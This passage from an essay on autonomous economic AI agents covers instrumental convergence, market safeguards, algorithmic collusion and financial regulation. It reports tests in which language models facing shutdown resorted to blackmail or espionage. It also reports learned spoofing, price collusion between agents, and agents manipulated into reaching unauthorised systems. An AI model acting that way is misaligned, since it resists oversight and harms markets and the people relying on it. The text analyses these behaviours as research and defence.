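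Random desires are also a strange starting point for predicting how real systems will behave. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the issue aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. The goals of trading programs are especially far from random, since their designers nearly always choose some version of profit. More resources usually help a program make a profit, so assuming random desires could understate the risk from these programs.

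Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This contradicts Gallow, who thinks goal preservation is one of the parts of the thesis that survives. The argument also seems to leave out agents that look ahead. While Omohundro's chess robot still wants to play chess, it can foresee that a new goal would mean less chess and act on that.

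Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One possible account is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability that the agent achieves it, but this doesn't specify what to compare that probability with. For a trading program, getting a higher trading limit could make a profit more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than getting on with the next trade would.

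The critics don't show that a capable agent would be safe to switch off. Their objections mostly concern how much one can conclude without knowing the agent's goal, its options and the costs. A firm can find out a good deal about all three for any particular trading agent.

### Testing the claim on language models

Language models allow more direct tests, because researchers can state a goal in words, tell the model that someone intends to shut it down or replace it, and give it ways to respond. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's tests of models facing conflicting goals or threats to their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies, sometimes after acknowledging that these were unethical. The paper adds that other developers' models have behaved in related ways under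 pressure, so one company's training methods can't be the whole explanation.

These results bear on the thesis much more directly than the Knight or petrol station cases, because the models had a reason to avoid being shut down, some understanding that it was coming and a way to interfere. The results show what models can do under that kind of pressure, but they don't show how often models would do it in actual use, because the researchers constructed the scenarios.

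Sornette and colleagues also offer a different explanation. Human writing is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and threats, and a model trained on it learns what people tend to do when they have leverage and few ways out. On this view, a model that blackmails someone is reproducing a familiar human strategy, without needing alien objectives or a survival instinct. Sornette and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because they expect safety training to make the strategy less likely without removing it, and think it could return when the stakes are high.

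Imitation and convergence can both be true. People may threaten those who could dismiss them because keeping a job helps with almost everything else they want, so the text a model imitates may already contain the results of instrumental reasoning. A model could also use what it has read to work out which means would help with its present goal. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar situations. An imitator should behave worst in scenes that resemble a story about blackmail or a rogue machine, while an agent that reasons about means should respond to whether staying on would help it reach its goal.

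The 2026 tests relevant to resource-seeking gave mixed results. Andon Labs saw less collusion from Opus 4.8 and then more from its successor, Fable 5. If power-seeking simply grew with capability, we would expect a steadier trend, but the trend is hard to interpret because each developer's safety training changes at the same time as its models' abilities.

A simulated market would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could give copies of one model very different tasks: sell a holding for as much as possible, buy the same shares cheaply, keep the price steady, or write an accurate daily summary without trading. Each copy would be able to ask for a higher trading limit or postpone its own scheduled shutdown. The shutdown would be scheduled before the task was finished for half of the copies, and afterwards for the other half, when staying on would no longer help.

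If the copies postponed the shutdown only when it threatened their task, whatever the task was, that would be strong evidence for instrumental convergence. If only the copies trading for money did it, the profit goal would be the more likely explanation. If copies still postponed the shutdown after finishing their work, that would suggest they were imitating fictional machines, or that training had given them some other reason to keep running.

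## How to monitor autonomous economic agents

An automatic limit on Knight Capital's holdings would have stopped its faulty router within seconds, but a limit like that would not stop petrol stations from keeping their prices a few cents too high. The failures had different causes, so they need different controls. Regulators already have rules for most of these failures, and they usually wrote them after something went wrong.

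| Failure | Main controls | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Limits outside the program, staged releases, kill switches | Harmful orders of an ordinary size |
| Interaction between programs | Trading pauses and price bands | Slow harm, and markets with no shared pause |
| Manipulation | Surveillance across accounts | Tactics that don't resemble known ones |
| Tacit collusion | Audits of pricing data | Sellers who overstate their costs |

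### Limits the program can't change

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers that trade on an exchange, or give customers access to one, to check every order automatically before sending it. These checks must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or appears to duplicate an earlier order. Only the broker may control the checks, so a customer's trading program can't loosen them.

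A limit on a trading program should sit outside the program, because a change to the program's own software can disable it. At Knight, a change to the router's software had disabled the counter that should have ended Power Peg's orders. Knight also had a $2 million account limit, but nothing enforced it. The firm built up positions at nearly $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost at once.

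The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, are more detailed. A firm must test a program away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on orders, positions and the number of exchanges it uses. Staff must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange. It also needs a throttle, which would soon have stopped Power Peg, to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on.

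A staged release works only if the new code does real work at each stage. Knight installed its code in stages, but customers' orders didn't carry the reused flag until 1 August. The early stages therefore revealed nothing, and all eight servers began receiving flagged orders on the same morning.

Kill switches have limits too. Cancelling a program's orders doesn't undo its trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. If a program has bought one asset and is about to sell another to offset the risk, switching it off may be riskier than leaving it on. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of a forum of firms and experts worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system. They also discussed whether AI agents would act too fast for people to decide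 in time to use one.

Some members asked whether any of this is new, since trading algorithms have been faster than people for years. Others answered that AI systems don't always do the same thing in the same situation, which matters most for testing. A fixed-rule program that passes a test will behave the same way later if the inputs are the same, but a learning program may have changed since the test, and so may an agent built on a language model that someone else maintains. The Bank of England minutes record that outside vendors often update their models at short notice, and that firms have little control over this. Checks made before release are therefore not much use once the vendor has replaced the model.

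Limits also work only if people set them at sensible levels, which Citigroup failed to do for its block on each stock. Even a well-chosen limit won't stop a manipulative scheme that uses orders of normal size.

### Pausing the whole market

In the flash crash of 2010, orders could bypass one exchange's safeguard by going to another. The American limit up-limit down rule, which began in April 2013, closed this gap. For a large company's shares, no exchange may carry out a trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. This band is wider for smaller companies and at certain times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes on every exchange.

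Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 before they fell. A 5% band around that price would have prevented sales below $37.98, and the average price that sets the band would have fallen slowly enough to leave time to pause trading.

The whole stock market also has a circuit breaker. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The American exchanges reviewed those halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

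Other evidence is less favourable. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found in Nasdaq order book data that pauses in single stocks helped traders settle on a new price but were followed by higher volatility and wider spreads. On 24 August 2015, price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the paused funds held shares that were still trading, which made it hard for arbitrageurs to keep the funds' prices in line with those of the shares. The pauses were meant as a safeguard, but they contributed to a breakdown in arbitrage of the kind that may have worsened the 2010 crash.

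A circuit breaker can also accelerate the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt soon have a reason to sell now, and their selling brings the halt closer. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model rational traders and find that volatility rises as prices approach the threshold. This may have happened in China in January 2016, when new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day of trading under these rules, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rules that evening.

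The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the pause, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so waiting to sell was risky. The five-second pause of 2010 did not create this risk. The evidence supports short pauses that apply everywhere at once more than long closures.

Only a fast price move triggers a trading pause, so a pause can't help against a cartel. It also needs an authority that covers the whole market. When forced selling hit cryptocurrencies in October 2025, no authority could pause all the exchanges. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of new guardrails for AI agents, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. The Bank of England hasn't adopted such a rule, but Project Logos could help test one.

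### Tracing orders to an owner

A spoofer uses both false and real orders. If both kinds go through one broker, that broker's surveillance software can compare how often each kind trades, as investigators did with Coscia's orders. A spoofer who sends each kind through a different broker is much harder to catch, because neither broker sees anything very strange.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the creation of the consolidated audit trail. Brokers and exchanges report to it every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options, with a code that identifies the customer across brokers. Investigators had needed nearly five months to publish their account of the 2010 flash crash, partly because no such record existed. But the audit trail doesn't cover futures, so it would have missed the futures orders that Coscia and Sarao placed.

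European order records go further by identifying the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out, as well as the client. A regulator who sees a suspicious pattern can therefore ask the firm about a particular algorithm.

Records of who owns each account may not be enough to monitor language-model agents. Suppose 10,000 customers of different brokers use agents built on the same model, and all of the agents sell after the same headline. The records would list 10,000 unrelated owners. To see what the sellers have in common, a regulator would also need to know which model and version each agent uses.

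Surveillance software is also limited because it looks for patterns someone has already described. Byrd's penalized programs scored low on a spoofing detector while other traders kept losing money. Monitoring traders' losses as well as suspicious orders would help. If a group of traders suddenly loses far more than usual whenever one program is active, that deserves an investigation even when the program's orders look normal.

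### Manipulation that nobody intended

Even if surveillance finds a program that has learned to spoof, its owner may not have broken the law. The ban on spoofing in American futures markets covers bids and offers made "with the intent to cancel" them before they trade. A firm that asked a learning program only for profit never asked it to spoof, and no programmer could truthfully testify that it did, as Coscia's programmer testified about him.

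Congress could have covered recklessness in the spoofing ban, as it did in the neighbouring clause of the same statute, which bans trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close of the day. General rules against fraud can also cover reckless conduct, so a firm that ignored clear signs of deception might still be liable under them, but they are a less direct way to bring a spoofing case.

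The European Union's market abuse regulation depends more on effects. It covers placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and it expressly includes algorithmic strategies. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The trader has a defence if the order had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent does matter in the most serious cases, for which EU law requires member states to provide criminal penalties.

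The table shows how three programs would probably fare if they traded in markets where these rules apply.

| Program | American ban on spoofing | EU rule on misleading signals |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia's software | A breach | A breach |
| A program that learned the same trades from a profit reward | Probably no breach, unless someone knew and let it continue | Probably a breach |
| A market maker's program that cancels large orders when prices change | No breach | Normally no breach |

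In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, Wellman and Rajan (2017) anticipated the case in the second row. They discuss arbitrage programs, which normally wait for a gap between two prices and trade on it. A more capable program might find ways to create the gap. Wellman and Rajan argue that as trading programs take more initiative, lawmakers will have to make the ethical and legal boundaries clearer.

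In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) are more pessimistic about the existing rules, including Europe's. They argue that legal concepts such as intent, fault and causation are hard to apply to programs whose reasoning nobody can follow. Removing intent from the definition of manipulation solves only part of the problem. The regulator still has to show that the program's orders caused a misleading signal, and then decide whether to hold the developer, the trading firm or a manager responsible.

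An effects-based rule also risks catching honest traders, whose large orders can move prices as false ones do. The third program in the table cancels orders for a good reason, but to an outside observer it may look a lot like the second.

One way to narrow the gap is to require firms to investigate alerts about their programs' trading, act on what they find, and keep the results. A firm may not intend anything when its program first begins to spoof. But if an alert describes the pattern and the firm leaves the program running because it makes money, the firm will find it much harder to claim ignorance. Prosecutors could use the records in place of a programmer's testimony.

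### Collusion without messages

Investigators of price-fixing traditionally look for emails, phone calls and meetings. They would find such evidence from Andon Labs' vending agents but not from the Q-learning programs or the GPT-4 sellers, which signaled only through their prices, and publishing prices is normal for any seller. Training agents to stop sending incriminating emails might remove the evidence without lowering the high prices.

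Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a different kind of evidence in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. A seller in a cartel gives up profit it could make by undercutting. An auditor can estimate that missed profit, called regret, from data the seller's own software collects. A seller with little regret was plausibly competing.

A version of the test works as follows:

1. The software records each price it charges, how likely it was to choose that price, and what it sold.
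2. The auditor groups together all the periods in which the seller charged the same price.
3. For each group, the auditor estimates what the seller would have earned at every other price, leaving its rivals' prices as they were.
4. If switching to the best alternative would have raised profit by more than a small allowance, the software fails.

The two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Each unit there costs 1 to supply.

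| Both sellers charge | Profit each | Best alternative price | Profit at that price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competition) | 0.223 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.032 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.338 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.074 |

A seller that charges the monopoly price gives up 22% in extra profit per period, and a large enough sample should reveal this loss. The same calculation would work for traders who hold back their orders.

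The auditor doesn't have to read the software's code or decide why prices are high. Programs fail the audit whether they threaten each other or have never learned that undercutting pays. This is an advantage because economists have long argued over which of these happened in the 2020 experiment. But software can also fail merely because it is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because a good pricing algorithm can be set up to pass.

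It is harder to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it rarely charged. The original test required software to keep some chance of charging every price, which many sellers would dislike. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes that requirement. Its auditor calculates the highest regret consistent with the data, and a seller passes only if even that figure is low.

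The test should examine each price separately. A weaker test would ask only whether one fixed price would have done better over the whole period. Software that passes the weaker test can still let a clever rival steer it towards high prices, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show.

A seller can cheat the audit by lying about its costs. In the table's market, a seller charging 1.925 would have no regret if each unit really cost it about 1.53. The auditor therefore has to check that the claimed costs are reasonable, which still requires some of the ordinary work of a competition case.

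The test also takes rivals' prices as given, which is unrealistic when a rival reacts within minutes. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's theory, the slow seller charges 4.29 because it knows the fast one will raise its price in response. The auditor would find that the slow seller could have earned 32.3 instead of 32.1 by charging about 4.02. The missed profit is only 0.4%, so a reasonable allowance would let this seller pass, even though customers pay more than they would if both sellers set prices at the same time.

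### What California and New York banned

Regret audits remain a proposal. American states have so far gone after shared software, which was the main problem in the RealPage case.

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law bars people from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

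New York's law is narrower and stricter. Since December 2025, residential landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents or other lease terms using software that gathers data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends what to charge. The ban applies whether or not the data is public, and a case doesn't require proof that the landlords agreed among themselves.

Neither law would do much about sellers like the simulated ones. Two companies that each train their own program on public prices have no shared algorithm and no agreement. If two petrol stations in California bought the same vendor's software, they would share an algorithm, but someone would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. New York's law doesn't require that proof, but it covers only housing.

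### The official position at the end of 2026

Most regulated firms don't yet let AI agents trade without supervision. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British financial firms in 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and each could report more than one kind.

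| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. At most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to in the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Ordinary trading algorithms have placed orders without individual approval for decades, so these figures don't mean that people approve most trades.

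DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the survey had AI policies or principles, but only around half did ongoing monitoring. 凤凰网 adds that 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. These figures are self-reported, and firms with poor controls may have been less willing to respond.

The Bank of England has avoided writing special rules for AI. Breeden (2026), in an April letter titled *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that the Bank keeps its rules neutral between technologies but is reviewing whether AI needs further guardrails. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

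By June, Breeden sounded less sure that existing rules would be enough. She said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a person involved in every action was probably unrealistic. She also suggested looking at whether an agent's objective could include public goals, such as a stable market. Including such goals would address misspecification more directly than any control on orders, but someone would have to define stability precisely enough to reward it. For example, an agent rewarded for small price changes might refuse to trade on real news.

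According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the November stability report describes the use of agents in important financial functions as still limited. It calls for safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents. The committee also warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner wanted. The Bank of England itself says trouble could also spread between firms through shared technologies and suppliers.

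The main international document comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. On 15 October 2026 it published 12 practices for firms that use AI, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists in full. They include regular testing and monitoring, human oversight in proportion to an agent's autonomy, and plans in case an outside supplier fails. One case study describes a large life insurer's tests, in which people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

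The practices are voluntary and too general to specify where a trading firm should set a limit. When the Board published a draft in June, it "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the draft accepted that people can't review everything agents do. Using AI to monitor AI is a sensible response to the volume of work, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its mistakes. If every version of the model treats a false headline as a good reason to sell, the monitor will approve the sale. A simple limit on sale size would avoid this problem.

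### What doesn't transfer to other agents

Stock markets are unusually easy to supervise. Trading passes through a small number of exchanges, which keep standard records, can pause all trading at once and can sometimes cancel trades. Each order comes through a broker that the regulator can fine. An agent that buys supplies, negotiates by email or runs an online shop operates without most of these safeguards.

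A well-known accident on Amazon shows what happens when there is no exchange to call a halt. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, retell it. In 2011 two booksellers used simple programs to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The second charged 1.270589 times the first one's price, perhaps because it didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy from its rival if someone ordered one. The price therefore rose by

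0.9963 × 1.270589 = 1.2659

or about 27% a day. At that rate a $100 book costs over $20 million after 52 days. The real one reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed and stepped in. A rule that paused any listing after a 20% rise in a day would have caught the problem on the first day, but nobody had such a rule for the price of a book.

Neither seller knew what program the other was using, and Chiodo and Müller argue that this ignorance is normal. No general register of deployed algorithms exists, so a developer can't find out what else is operating in the same place. They propose registers, licences for developers and users, and monitoring requirements. They also note that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems. Halving the number of programs from 100 to 50 cuts the number of pairs by about three quarters, from 4,950 to 1,225.

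A register would help investigators after an accident, but it might not prevent one. Each bookseller's rule was a single multiplication, and a register would have to be enormous to include every rule that simple. Knowing that both sellers used pricing software would not have been enough either, because the runaway price depended on the particular pair of numbers they multiplied by.

An agent's actions can be hard to record, even when its owner wants to keep records. An exchange timestamps every order in the same format, but an agent's work may be spread across emails, websites, payment systems and files, each with its own log or none. An investigator who wanted to calculate regret, or compare cancelled orders with completed ones, would first have to reconstruct what the agent did and what it could have done.

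Even on an exchange, a firm can't always get mistaken trades cancelled. Most of Knight's purchases stood. Elsewhere, some actions can't be reversed at all. A bank may recover a mistaken card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final, and an email proposing a minimum price to a competitor can't be taken back once it has been read. Controls on such actions have to work before the agent acts. If people can't realistically approve every action, firms could require approval only for those that are both costly and hard to undo.

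It can also be difficult to tell whose agent it is. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Some firms have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that Britain's regime for senior managers, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm, will stay as it is. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The regime gives a regulator someone to question about a bank's agent, but it doesn't help much with an agent that a customer set up at home using one company's model and another's trading account.

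The principle behind the market access rule should transfer better than any of these. A bank can cap spending on an agent's card at $200 a day without understanding the model or trusting its owner's instructions. The limit has to be kept where the agent can't change it, which is harder to ensure when the agent has a computer and a password than it was for programs that could only send orders. A spending limit also doesn't prevent harmful actions that require no payment, such as emailing the owner's competitors.
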